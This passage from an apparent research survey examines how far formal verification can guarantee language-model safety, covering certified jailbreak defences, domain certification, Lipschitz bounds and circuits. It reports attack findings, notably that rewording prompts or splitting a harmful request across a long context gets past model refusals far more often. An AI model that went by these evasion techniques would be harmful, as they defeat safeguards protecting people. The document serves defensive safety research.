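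A bound for one prompt is of limited use because a model often behaves differently on similar prompts. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. Gross and colleagues saw the probability of male terms shift noticeably when they replaced "player" with "athlete" or "contestant".

One response is to check every neighbouring prompt. A 20-token prompt has about a million one-token variations, which would take one GPU about 50 days at BEAVER's average speed of about four and a half seconds per prompt. It has about 475 billion two-token variations, which would take nearly 70,000 years. Even those checks could miss a rewording of the same request, which can easily differ from the original in every token.

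Another approach adds randomness to prove something about the whole neighbourhood at once. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) describes a system in which the model repeatedly sees a random selection of *k* of the prompt's *N* tokens, and the most common verdict wins. Suppose an attacker changes *R* of the tokens, and let ρ be the probability that a random selection contains none of the changed tokens. The paper proves that the verdict stays the same if the winner's lead over the runner-up, as a share of the votes, is greater than 2 − 2ρ.

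A lead can never exceed 100%, so ρ has to be more than one half. For a prompt of 100 tokens with 5 changed, that means the model can see at most 12 tokens at a time. It is often impossible to tell what someone is asking from 12 scattered tokens out of 100, so the method depends on training a model to cope with very little context. If the model sees the whole prompt, the method gives no certificate at all. (That does not prove that the model is fragile, only that this method cannot show otherwise.)

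Related certificates depend on assumptions about the attack. SmoothLLM, an earlier defence, also changes the prompt at random, and its guarantee assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) assumes only that the attack then fails with high probability. This is more believable, but estimates of that probability must come from known attacks, and a new attack may behave differently.

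In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) define a region as a probability distribution over prompts, because they regard small wording changes as toy specifications and think local failures are inevitable in such a large input space. For example, a developer might draw a network of related questions, and the software would generate conversations by following random paths through it. Sampling then gives a bound on how often the model misbehaves across the distribution. By combining this method with BEAVER, they showed with 95% confidence that the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 reveals a private email address at least 24% of the time under one set of adversarial prompts.

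Such regions can be large and realistic. But the bound applies to an average over prompts that the developer's program generates, so the model could still do terribly on a few of them.

### Adding the regions together

Suppose a developer has divided the prompts into regions that don't overlap. Region *i* receives a share *wᵢ* of all use, and the probability of harm there is at most *bᵢ*. The share *w*₀ falls outside every region, and since nobody has proved anything about it, the developer has to assume the worst. The probability that a randomly chosen use of the model ends in harm is then at most

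*w*₁*b*₁ + *w*₂*b*₂ + … + *w*₀

For example, suppose 90% of use falls in a region with a bound of one in a million and 9.9% in a region with a bound of one in 10,000, which leaves 0.1% uncovered. The total bound is about one in 990, and nearly all of it comes from the uncovered 0.1%, so better proofs about the two regions would hardly change it. To get the total below one in a million, the developer would first have to get the uncovered share below one in a million.

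The shares are estimates too. If a developer checks 10,000 past prompts and finds that all fall inside the regions, the uncovered share could still be as high as 5.3 in 10,000, by the same formula as before. When the bounds are statistical, their chances of being wrong add up. A hundred bounds that each hold with 99% confidence may give no confidence that they all hold, so each one must hold with higher confidence, which takes more samples.

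The rule assumes that the shares describe how people will use the model, but someone who wants a harmful response doesn't choose prompts in proportion to past use. Because the shares add up to 1, the total is a weighted average of the bounds, with the uncovered part counting as 1. A user who can choose the region can put all the weight on the largest bound. In the example, a user who sends only uncovered prompts raises the bound from one in 990 to 1, which guarantees nothing.

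If the software rejects every prompt outside the two regions, the bound for this user is one in 10,000 per attempt, so a user who tries 10,000 times might expect one harmful response. The bound also has to hold for each prompt in a region separately. An average over the region, like those from Chaudhary and colleagues, gives no protection because the user chooses the prompt as well as the region.

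### Harm spread across a long input

Language models now accept very long inputs, so a harmful request can be split into fragments that reveal its aim only when the model combines them. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models still refuse such requests. Its benchmark uses 100 harmful requests from a public collection and three structures that differ in how much the model has to infer. The 15 models tested included open ones with at least 20 billion parameters and closed ones whose size is not public.

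When the input stated the request openly, the models responded safely 95% of the time on average, even in contexts of 64,000 tokens. When they had to infer it, the average fell to between 40% and 45%. The models were good at piecing together harmless aims presented in the same way, so the failures don't seem to come from poor reading. Longer reasoning helped but didn't close the gap. Results varied widely, and GPT-5.2 did best at the longest length, with 75% to 82%. Developers have released stronger models since, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

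Certifying every passage in a document does not certify the whole document, because passages that are harmless separately can be harmful together, as with Spera's two capabilities. A verifier therefore has to certify regions made up of whole inputs. There are about 10^300,000 possible inputs of 64,000 tokens, and a single input has 3.2 billion one-token variations. Certificates that rely on hiding most of the tokens would do badly here, because hiding any one fragment may hide the input's aim.

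### A narrower promise that covers every prompt

A guarantee can cover every prompt at once if the property is narrow enough. In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) consider an operator who wants a chatbot to stick to one subject, such as medicine. They guarantee that, whatever the prompt, the system produces a given off-topic answer with probability at most ε.

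The operator trains a small guide model from scratch on text about the permitted subject. When a user sends a prompt *x*, the main model proposes an answer *y* of *N* tokens. The software then compares *L*(*y*|*x*), the main model's probability of giving this answer to this prompt, with *G*(*y*), the guide's probability of writing the same text without seeing any prompt. If *L*(*y*|*x*) is more than 2^(*kN*) times *G*(*y*), where *k* is a threshold the operator chooses, the software discards the answer. After *T* failed attempts, it declines to answer.

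The proof is short. An answer gets through only if *L*(*y*|*x*) is at most 2^(*kN*) · *G*(*y*), so no single attempt can deliver it with a higher probability than that. With *T* attempts, the probability is at most

2^(*kN*) · *T* · *G*(*y*)

The prompt does not appear in this expression, and the guide never receives it. The bound therefore holds for all prompts of any length, including adversarial ones, so there is no need to divide them into regions.

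Emde and colleagues tried this with main models of 2 and 8 billion parameters and guides of 34 to 184 million. In the medical case, they set the threshold so that every off-topic answer in their test set had a probability of at most one in 100,000. With a single attempt, the system rejected 15% of the proper medical answers. The main model's score on a medical benchmark fell from 73.4% to 66.7%, and to 47.7% with a limit of one in ten billion.

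Each bound applies to only one exact wording. If a text has 34 places where either of two words would do, it has about 17 billion versions. Even if the bound on each version is one in ten billion, the bounds add up to more than 1, so they don't rule out the system producing one of those versions. Adding up the bounds over all forbidden answers would require knowing the guide's total probability of writing one, and nobody can list all those answers.

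The guide also scores an answer without considering the question. In an example from Emde and colleagues, a tax chatbot may properly say "Once a year" when asked how often a tax report is due, but it might give the same answer when asked how often to shower. They acknowledge that a small guide often cannot tell a statement from its opposite, so their method can stop a model from discussing a subject but probably can't make it behave well on the subjects it is allowed to discuss.

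That makes the approach hard to extend to a general assistant. A guide for a medical chatbot has not been trained on instructions for making a weapon, so it assigns them a very low probability. A guide for an assistant that also helps with university chemistry would have to be trained on a good deal of chemistry, and would assign hazardous text a much higher probability. The guarantee also applies only to the main model and the filter together. Wadhwa and colleagues want to verify the model itself because anyone who has its weights can run it without a filter.

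## Can layers be certified one at a time?

Someone could verify the model itself layer by layer, without a filter or a separate check for every prompt. Researchers do this in two main ways. Set propagation tracks all the activations that a set of inputs can produce and shows that none leads to a bad output. A layerwise error bound compares the model with a replacement that is easier to check and puts an upper limit on how much the two can differ.

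### Following a set of activations

Set propagation starts with a set *A*₀ of input vectors, such as every vector within a small distance of a prompt's token vectors. The verifier finds a set *A*₁ that contains everything the first layer can produce from *A*₀, then a set *A*₂ that contains everything the second layer can produce from *A*₁, and so on. If the last set contains only safe outputs, the model is safe on all of *A*₀. The steps combine by the assume-guarantee rule, because the proof for each layer assumes that the layer's inputs lie in the set proved for the previous layer.

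The true set of activations soon has a very complicated shape, so verifiers enclose it in a simpler one. A box, for example, has a lower and an upper limit for each number, but it doesn't include how the numbers are related. Suppose one layer copies *x*, which lies between −1 and 1, into two places, and the next layer subtracts one copy from the other. The answer is always 0, but the box only limits each copy to between −1 and 1, so the verifier puts the answer between −2 and 2. A zonotope avoids this mistake because it represents every number as a sum of shared unknowns. According to *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026), zonotopes pass through a layer's matrix multiplication exactly. They lose precision at nonlinear steps such as ReLU.

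Any slack in one set carries over to the next, so much depends on finding tight sets between layers. Duong, Shriver and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, built a tool that searches for them. Their worked example splits a small network into two halves, with two numbers passing from the first to the second. An ordinary verifier proves that these numbers stay within ±5 and ±10, but those bounds are too loose to show that the second half works as required. Sample inputs only produce numbers within ±2 and ±4, so the tool tries bounds in between, ±3 and ±5. The verifier can't prove those, but it can prove ±4 and ±7, which are tight enough for the second half.

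Splitting a network this way saves a lot of memory. Two leading verifiers ran out of memory on a 24-gigabyte GPU when image classifiers had more than nine blocks. Duong and colleagues verified nearly seven times as many problems as existing tools across 140 specifications and seven networks, none of which was a language model.

### Following an error

For the layerwise error bound, suppose each block has a replacement. Let *ε*ᵢ be the largest difference between the outputs of block *i* and its replacement on the same input. Let *L*ᵢ be the replacement's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can magnify a difference between two inputs.

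Both models start from the same vectors, so after block 0 they differ by at most *ε*₀. Block 1 can magnify that difference by *L*₁ and adds an error of its own, so the difference is now at most *L*₁*ε*₀ + *ε*₁. After block 2 it is at most *L*₂*L*₁*ε*₀ + *L*₂*ε*₁ + *ε*₂. In general, each block's error gets multiplied by the Lipschitz constants of all the later blocks, and after the last block, *n*, the total error is at most

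*ε*₀(*L*₁*L*₂…*L*ₙ) + *ε*₁(*L*₂…*L*ₙ) + … + *ε*ₙ

Andric proved this theorem in Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, so the formula is not in doubt. The theorem requires each *ε*ᵢ to hold for every possible input, but BlockCert measures it on only a few prompts.

### What BlockCert measured

Andric tested replacements for the 22 blocks of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter chat model, on four short prompts totalling 90 tokens and ten harder ones totalling 251. A block's coverage is the share of token positions at which the replacement's output matches the original's to within a small tolerance, such as 0.01. Average coverage ranged from 94.5% to 100%, depending on the block. With every block replaced, the model predicted the test text as well as before, to within rounding. Three blocks of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 also passed, as did the blocks tested in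 GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), where the average error was about two ten-millionths.

However, Andric made the replacements by copying each block's weights into the new format without simplifying or refitting anything, so any remaining errors come from numerical differences between two pieces of software. The certificates therefore measure how accurately one program reproduces another's results, and they contain no explanation of what a block does. They are still useful as records because their digital fingerprints reveal whether anyone has altered the weights. The format could also hold a simplified block, if someone had one.

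Andric also published errors and Lipschitz constants for five of TinyLlama's blocks, enough to try out the theorem. The last column below shows how large each block's error could be by the end if these five blocks were the whole chain.

| Block | Error of the replacement | Lipschitz constant | Possible error at the end of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0020 | 600,000 | 6 × 10^18 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 210,000 | 9 × 10^13 |
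| 10 | 0.011 | 180,000 | 9 × 10^8 |
| 15 | 0.024 | 160,000 | 12,000 |
| 20 | 0.041 | 490,000 | 0.041 |

An error of 0.002 in block 0 could grow to about 6 × 10^18. The largest difference Andric observed anywhere in the model, with replacements in place, was about 2.13. If the other 17 blocks have similar constants, the bound for all 22 would be above 10^100.

Even this enormous number isn't a proven bound. A verifier certified the constants for the MLP sublayers only within a distance of 1 from a given point, and after block 5 the error from block 0 could be 420 (0.002 × 210,000), far outside that region. The attention constants are doubtful too. Andric computed them from the weights, but the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that standard attention has no Lipschitz constant that holds for all inputs, because the bound grows with the length of the text and the size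 of the activations. The block errors may also be too small. The 0.024 for block 15 is labelled as a worst case, but elsewhere in Andric's paper the same figure is given as the mean.

In one experiment, Andric scaled the output of block 15's MLP down to about a third, which changed the activations there by up to 4.26. Six blocks later, at the end of the model, the change was at most 42.23, roughly ten times as large, whereas block 20's constant alone would allow it to reach two million.

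### Why the bounds are so loose

Multiplying Lipschitz constants assumes that the worst case in one layer feeds into the worst case in the next. Suppose a layer multiplies one number by 10 and another by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 10, so the product is 100, but together they leave both numbers unchanged. With 22 blocks, each containing attention and an MLP, there are many chances to overestimate like this.

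The constants also cover activations that no prompt produces. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained a 145-million-parameter transformer whose bound allowed it to magnify differences by a factor of 10^264. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest number in its activations was 160.

The loose bound could in principle hide a real danger, because attackers look for inputs that ordinary prompts miss. An error much larger than the 2.13 observed on 251 tokens could still occur on other inputs, though the bound of 10^18 is not a reason to expect one.

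### What could tighten them

One option is to use smaller regions, because a layer's Lipschitz constant near a particular input can be far lower than its constant over all inputs. Better formulas also help. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) derives a local bound that depends on how attention is spread over the tokens. In an image transformer of about 300 million parameters, this bound was tighter than earlier ones for every head in every layer.

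But a region can become too small to be of much use. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) certified regions with a radius of 0.001 to 0.002 around prompts in GPT-2 small. This is only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest single-token change, so the regions contain no other prompt. Certification may fail for larger regions because the claim is false there. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) found that replacing one word with a synonym changed the model's next-token prediction in 21% of cases.

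Another option is to bound several layers together, so that the bound accounts for cancellations between them. Zhang and colleagues tried to prove that an attention head keeps attending most to the same token under any small change to the input. CROWN, a standard verification method, could prove this in 43.5% of cases in GPT-2's first layer but only 0.2% in the second. Their own kind of set, propagated one layer at a time, proved no cases in the second layer. When they instead approximated all the earlier computation by a single linear function with an error term, the rate rose to 47.9%. A search for counterexamples found none in 78.1% of cases, so the true rate is between 47.9% and 78.1% if the error term is right. Zhang and colleagues estimated that term from samples and enlarged it for safety, so the result is strong evidence but not quite a proof.

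This success also counts somewhat against certifying layers one at a time, because a verifier gains less from dividing the model when it has to treat more layers as a unit.

Developers can also train for small constants, but so far this has reduced accuracy. When Newhouse and colleagues kept their 145-million-parameter model's bound below 10, it predicted 21% of next tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. Only the version with the 10^264 bound matched the ordinary model. A 2-million-parameter model trained on Shakespeare reached 60% accuracy with a bound below 2, so the loss of accuracy may depend a lot on the size of the model and the difficulty of the text.

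Training only the replacement takes less compute than changing the model too. Ladner and Althoff studied replacements that differ from the original. These networks approximate a layer's activations, or the output of its MLP, with many units. Only a few units are active at a time, so that people can label them. In GPT-2, both the certified error and the worst error found by an attack were larger in later layers, so at least part of the increase is real and not just the result of a loose bound. Retraining one replacement with the verifier's bound as part of its objective cut the certified error by about 90%.

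### How large a transformer can verifiers handle?

The vision transformers in the 2026 verification competition have at most 76,000 parameters and classify small pictures. The verifier has to show that a picture's label stays the same when every colour value changes by at most 1/255. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports the same sizes for the previous year. Competition benchmarks show what the field considers a fair challenge, but they aren't a hard limit on what can be verified.

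Alpha-beta-CROWN, which extends CROWN, won in both years. The 2026 runner-up finished less than 3% behind. Ladner and colleagues report that its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Writing a good verifier has evidently become much easier, so these limits could change quickly if they were due to the programming effort required.

One benchmark in the competition concerns language and safety. It tests whether a network recognizes a medical question, or a question about whether the user is talking to a robot, when someone rewords the question. The network has about 4,000 parameters and takes as input 30 numbers that a separate language model computes from the sentence, and nobody verifies that language model.

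Outside the competition, researchers have worked on larger models by proving more limited claims. Zhang and colleagues checked whether GPT-2 small keeps the same most probable next token throughout a tiny region. Again using the sampled error term, they succeeded for 45 of 50 prompts when they compared that token with only the 20 leading candidates, and for 20 of 50 when they compared it with the whole vocabulary. Their largest model was GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters, where checking attention in the second layer took about 45 minutes per sample. Ladner and Althoff worked inside open models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. Because verifiers can't yet carry a set through the whole model, they had to build each layer's input set from sampled prompts, so the guarantees for separate layers don't combine.

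### From activations to refusals

Suppose all these bounds became tight, and someone proved that the scores a model and its replacement give each token always differ by at most 0.05. The probability of any single token could then differ by a factor of at most *e*^0.1, or about 10%. Over a response of 200 tokens, the factor could reach *e*^20, which is nearly 500 million. A harmful response of that length with a probability of one in a trillion in the replacement could have a probability of about one in 2,000 in the original.

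The size of a change in activations is also a poor predictor of its effect on behaviour. Andric's edit to block 15 of TinyLlama moved the final activations by up to 42. According to a simple keyword check, the model then refused 3 of 12 harmful requests instead of none, and still answered all 12 harmless ones. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, removing the MLP from any of three blocks changed neither score. The effect probably depends on the direction in which the activations move and the layer where they move, which a bound on distance doesn't measure.

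The bound also guarantees only that two models behave alike. Before the edit, TinyLlama refused none of the harmful requests, so a perfect replacement would refuse none of them either, even though every certificate would be correct. Guaranteeing refusal would still require proving that the replacement refuses. When the replacement is a copy of the original, that is no easier than proving that the original refuses.

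## Can a guarantee rest on a circuit?

A circuit might be easier to verify than an exact copy of the network, because it leaves part of the network out. To get guarantees, some researchers prove that a circuit can stand in for the network, so that facts about the circuit also hold for the network. Others use the circuit to explain how the network works, which helps them write a shorter proof about the whole network.

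### A circuit as a stand-in

Researchers usually test a circuit by running it on sample inputs and comparing its outputs with the full network's, which leaves the inputs in between untested. Hadad and colleagues cover those too with a paired encoding, which joins the full network to a copy of the circuit with everything outside the circuit held constant. Both receive the same input, and together they form a single network with two sets of outputs. An ordinary verifier can then try to prove that these never differ by more than the tolerance δ anywhere in the region.

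To find a circuit, their program starts with the whole network and goes through the components one by one, removing each if the verifier can prove that the rest stays within the tolerance. For comparison, they ran a version that checked only sampled inputs. They tried both on four small image networks, whose components were single neurons or image filters. Each region consisted of the inputs close to any of three pictures.

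| Task | Components in the network | Circuits from sampling: average size | Share that held across the region | Proved circuits: average size | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 seconds |
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 seconds |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 seconds |
| Small photographs | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 seconds |

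Sampling took less than a second per circuit, but most of the resulting circuits failed somewhere in the region. They were only about one to three components smaller than the proved circuits, which all held throughout the region, as their proofs guaranteed.

A proof of this kind can be combined with a proof about the circuit to give a guarantee about the network. Suppose the output scores of the circuit and the network never differ by more than δ in the region. If someone then proves that the circuit always scores refusing more than 2δ above complying there, the network must also score refusing higher. Other parts of the network can't produce the harmful answer by another route within the region, because the first proof compared the circuit with the full network, but they still could outside it.

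The paired network contains the whole original as well as the circuit, so a verifier that can handle it could probably have checked the original for refusals directly. Using the circuit saves computation only if someone wants to check many properties of the same circuit and the circuit is much smaller than the network. Here the proved circuits kept about a quarter of the photograph network, but more than half of the traffic-sign network and almost seven of the eight filters in the taxiing network.

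### What the rest of the network is doing

Leaving a component out means replacing it with some value. Researchers often use zero, which the component may never take, or the component's average over some samples. In a real run, the rest of the network takes different values for every input.

Hadad and colleagues therefore also prove a second property, patching robustness. For a few reference inputs, the circuit's output must stay within the tolerance when the rest of the network is set to the values it would have on any input in the region. To check this, they give the circuit and the full network different inputs, and fill the gaps in the circuit with the full network's activations.

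Depending on the network, between 38% and 58% of the circuits that the program found using zeros had this property, as did 33% to 63% of those it found using averages. Each proof took between three minutes and an hour and a half. In the photograph network, the circuits proved to tolerate anything the rest might do kept about 66 of the 72 filters, which is nearly the whole network.

### More than one right answer

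A behaviour may have several circuits, though people often speak of "the" circuit for it. Hadad and colleagues show this with a toy network that takes two bits, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and combines the outputs of six components by exclusive or (⊕). Component 1 computes *x*₂, components 2 and 3 both compute *x*₁, components 4 and 5 both compute *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂, and component 6 always outputs 0. Components 2 and 3 cancel, as do 4 and 5, so the network outputs *x*₂.

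They use this network to distinguish four grades of minimality:

- A quasi-minimal circuit has at least one component that it can't do without. Components 1 to 5 together are an example.
- A locally minimal circuit fails if it loses any single component. Components 1, 2 and 3 meet this condition, but losing both 2 and 3 does no harm, since component 1 works alone.
- A subset-minimal circuit fails if it loses any component or group of components. Components 2 and 4 are an example, because *x*₁ ⊕ (*x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂) = *x*₂.
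- A cardinally minimal circuit is the smallest that exists, here component 1.

Component 1 alone reproduces the network exactly on every input, and so do components 2 and 4 together, though the two circuits share no components. Since 2 and 3 are interchangeable, as are 4 and 5, there are five subset-minimal circuits. A researcher who found component 1 would report that the network copies its second input, while one who found components 2 and 4 would describe a calculation involving both inputs.

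Adding a component can also break a circuit. Component 1 works alone but fails together with component 2, so a program that removes one component at a time can get stuck with components 1, 2 and 3. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if a circuit must meet both of their robustness conditions at once, the patching region is at least as large as the input region, and the activations satisfy a further technical condition. Removing components one at a time then always ends at a subset-minimal circuit, though not necessarily the smallest one.

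Trained networks raise the same problem. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that researchers can arrive at several distinct circuits for the same language model behaviour, depending on how they analyse it. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe two teams that studied the same small model, trained on an algebra task, and gave contradictory explanations that both looked valid.

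Any of the circuits will do as a stand-in, but someone who wants to remove a harmful ability has to deal with all of them, because a circuit that nobody found may still produce the behaviour. That requires a set of components that includes at least one from every circuit capable of the behaviour. In the toy network, the smallest such sets have three components, such as 1, 2 and 3. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) calls such a set a necessary circuit and proves that finding one within a given size is NP-hard.

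### How hard it is to find a circuit

Adolfi and colleagues proved similar results for many other questions about circuits in MLPs. Finding a circuit of at most a given size that matches the network on one input is NP-complete. Finding one that matches it on every input belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is harder. You can check a proposed circuit on one input by running it once, but checking it on every input is itself a verification problem.

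Finding the smallest circuit is hard even in a shallow network, and no fast method can reliably get close to it. A guarantee doesn't need the smallest circuit, but these results apply to any size limit someone might set.

One can quickly find a quasi-minimal circuit for a single input, which is the weakest grade of circuit. Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed record of popular discovery methods, which remove components one at a time and run fast. These methods probably solve this easy problem, so their circuits often contain unnecessary parts and stop matching the network on new inputs.

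These are worst-case theorems about MLPs of any size. Adolfi and colleagues accept that real networks might have structure that makes the search easier, though they think the experiments so far are evidence against this.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

The other use of a circuit accounts for every part of the model. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* studies 151 copies of a one-layer transformer, each with about 8,300 parameters and trained to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right 99.92% of the time.

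Each proof gives a lower bound on a model's accuracy over all possible inputs. The first part is a theorem that a certain program, given the weights of any model of this type, always outputs a number no higher than the model's true accuracy. The second part is the record of running that program on the model's actual weights. This record is much longer than the theorem, so the researchers measured a proof's length by the number of operations the program performs.

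The simplest program tries all 16.8 million inputs. To write a more efficient one, the researchers worked out how the models solve the task. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it and copies whatever it attends to, so the model usually outputs the largest number.

The "cubic" proof works because attention takes a weighted average. If neither of two small numbers causes an error when it appears twice, a mixture of the two can't either. To cover the input 5, 20, 60, 31, it is enough to check simpler inputs such as 5, 5, 60, 31 and 20, 20, 60, 31. The proof has to consider only the largest number, the last number and one other, so the work grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power or more.

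The "sub-cubic" proofs also avoid going through all those triples. They take the worst case for each part of the model separately and add up the results.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy (average of 151 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2^47 (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2^25 (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without one refinement | 2^21 (about 2 million) | 34.9% |

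The cubic proof takes about four million times less work than checking every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. That is impressive, but five points is a lot for a safety property. A bound of 95.3% allows nearly 790,000 wrong answers, while a typical model gives about 13,000.

The cubic proof would also be too slow for a realistic vocabulary, even for a model with one layer. A vocabulary of 160,000 tokens has about four quadrillion triples. Larger models would need proofs more like the sub-cubic ones, whose bounds are much weaker.

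The refinement in the last row removes the kind of slack that boxes cause in set propagation. Suppose a score is the sum of *y*, which lies between 0 and 10, and a second part that equals −*y* plus something tiny. Taking the worst case of each part separately gives a lower bound of about −10, although the sum is always close to 0. The researchers move the predictable portion of the second part into the first before taking worst cases. This doubled the proved accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

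### The part nobody can explain

No explanation covers everything a network does. Interpretability researchers usually test an explanation by setting the unexplained parts to zero or to typical values and checking whether the network still works. A proof can't assume typical values, so it has to assume that the unexplained parts take whatever values would do the most damage.

Small errors can add up quickly. Suppose an explanation leaves 10,000 errors, each of which moves a score up or down by 0.01. If the directions are random, the errors mostly cancel and the total is typically about 1. In the worst case, they all go the same way and the total is 100. The proof has to use 100 unless it shows that the errors can't all go the same way.

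The researchers ran into this problem inside a single attention head. A product of four matrices determines how much attention each number receives, and one simple pattern, about 600 times stronger than the next, dominates that product. Replacing the product with this pattern causes very little error. But multiplying the matrices takes time, so the researchers also tried simplifying each matrix before multiplying. When they assumed the worst about how the four small errors might combine, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, and the resulting accuracy bound was worthless. The layerwise bounds on TinyLlama reached 10^18 in a similar way.

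They suspect that there is often no short explanation people could understand for why such errors don't build up. If so, the problem will get worse with every layer.

A bound can still be used to test how good an explanation is, because among the 151 models, those whose attention followed the simple pattern more closely tended to get tighter bounds from proofs of the same type. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applies this test to the contradictory explanations that Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe, and to a new one. It turns them into proofs and finds that the new explanation gives tighter bounds with shorter proofs. So far, compact proofs have probably done more to settle arguments about explanations than to guarantee anything about a model that people use.

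### From attention to MLPs

The models that pick the largest number have no MLP, which makes them much simpler than a normal transformer. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies one-layer transformers that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. Each model has roughly 200,000 parameters and an MLP of 512 neurons. Other researchers had already described what goes into the MLP and what comes out, but they had confirmed the step in between only by trying every input.

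Yip and colleagues found that the neurons together approximate the area under a curve, with each neuron contributing one thin rectangle. Calculus gives a limit on how far the sum of the rectangles can be from the true area, so the researchers could bound the error from the weights alone.

They did this for each of the four curves that their main model uses. The proved limits on the error ranged from 48% to 70% of the correct value, where a limit of 100% would have shown nothing. The actual errors were only 3% to 5%. Part of the gap arises because the rectangles overlap in some places and leave spaces in others. These errors partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues knew no efficient way to account for that.

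The explanation also fit some models better than others. Of 151 models trained in the same way from different starting points, 100 matched it in all their neurons. Developers who relied on such an explanation would have to check it again after retraining.

In all this work, people wrote a new proof for each kind of model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) calls this the key bottleneck and outlines a general recipe. The recipe uses a crosscoder, a second network that learns to describe a model's activations at many layers with one shared list of features. The proof starts from these features and adds up the errors from layer to layer, much as BlockCert's theorem does.

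A test of this approach used a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, about 4,000 times larger than the models that pick the largest number. The bounds for a single MLP layer were informative, but the bound for the whole model was not. One source of error is that several features usually act on the same neuron at once. In a standard crosscoder, the strongest feature accounted for about 30% of the total effect on a neuron, on average. Training the crosscoder to favour one feature per neuron raised this to 80% but made its descriptions of the activations about 20% less accurate. This training may lead to better bounds for the whole model, but it has not done so yet.

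### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on picking the largest number, is now trying something less strict than proof. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) aims to predict a network's behavior better than random sampling can. To do this, ARC wants to use what it calls mechanistic estimates, which are derived from the structure of a computation without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones.

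A researcher at ARC gives an example from number theory in a personal account, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. Suppose you score each number up to 2^30, about a billion, +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and you want to estimate the average score. You check 1,000 numbers, and 520 score +1 and 480 score −1, for a total of 40. Sampling divides 40 by 1,000 and gives an estimate of 0.04. A mechanistic estimate treats each unchecked number as equally likely to score +1 or −1, unless there is a reason to think otherwise. It therefore divides 40 by 2^30 and gives almost exactly zero, which is much closer to the truth.

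The same presumption keeps errors from building up in the estimate. Given 10,000 unexplained errors of size 0.01, a mechanistic estimate would treat their directions as unrelated and put the total at around 1, not 100. But the presumption can be wrong, and then so is the estimate. ARC holds that whenever this happens, there is some structural reason that a better estimate could include. That may be true, but until someone includes it, the estimate gives no sound bound.

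Mechanistic estimates are attractive for safety because they might give the probability of a harmful response that no sample has ever produced. ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output of MLPs with random weights more efficiently than sampling. Trained networks are harder to estimate because training has put structure into their weights.

In January 2026 ARC released AlgZoo, a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, to show how hard such networks are to understand. The best-studied ones take a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

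The smallest of these networks has 10 parameters and takes two numbers as input. ARC calculated from the weights that it makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries, which is very close to the measured rate. To judge whether an explanation is complete, ARC counts the bits of coincidence that the explanation leaves unexplained. Here there were about 40, including 22 from two pairs of quantities that happened to be equal to within one part in 2,048. ARC considers the explanation complete because training probably needed about that much selection to produce the network.

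The second network has 32 parameters, reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC believes it understands this one more or less fully. The third has 432 parameters, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out roughly what 5 of its 16 neurons do. One keeps track of the largest number before the most recent one. Most of the other 11 have dense connections that ARC couldn't untangle, and it couldn't use its partial understanding to estimate the network's accuracy as well as sampling does. ARC published this network as an open challenge.

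It is discouraging that a network with 432 parameters was so hard to understand, since a language model can easily do the same task. ARC agrees that fully understanding large models probably has to wait until networks of this size are easy to understand. But it doesn't expect people to do the work by hand, and is looking for an algorithm that finds the explanations.

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the executive director describes ARC's approach as two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which the director thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour through training, which the director puts at less than even odds. The director gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete, and expects that if the approach fails, there is a good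 chance of finding out within a year.

The ARC researcher makes a point about deception much like Spera's about capabilities. A model can be deceptive even though no single neuron can be, because deception depends on how the components interact. ARC tries to address this by building its estimates from simple terms that it has reason to treat as unrelated to each other.

### What AI-written proofs could change

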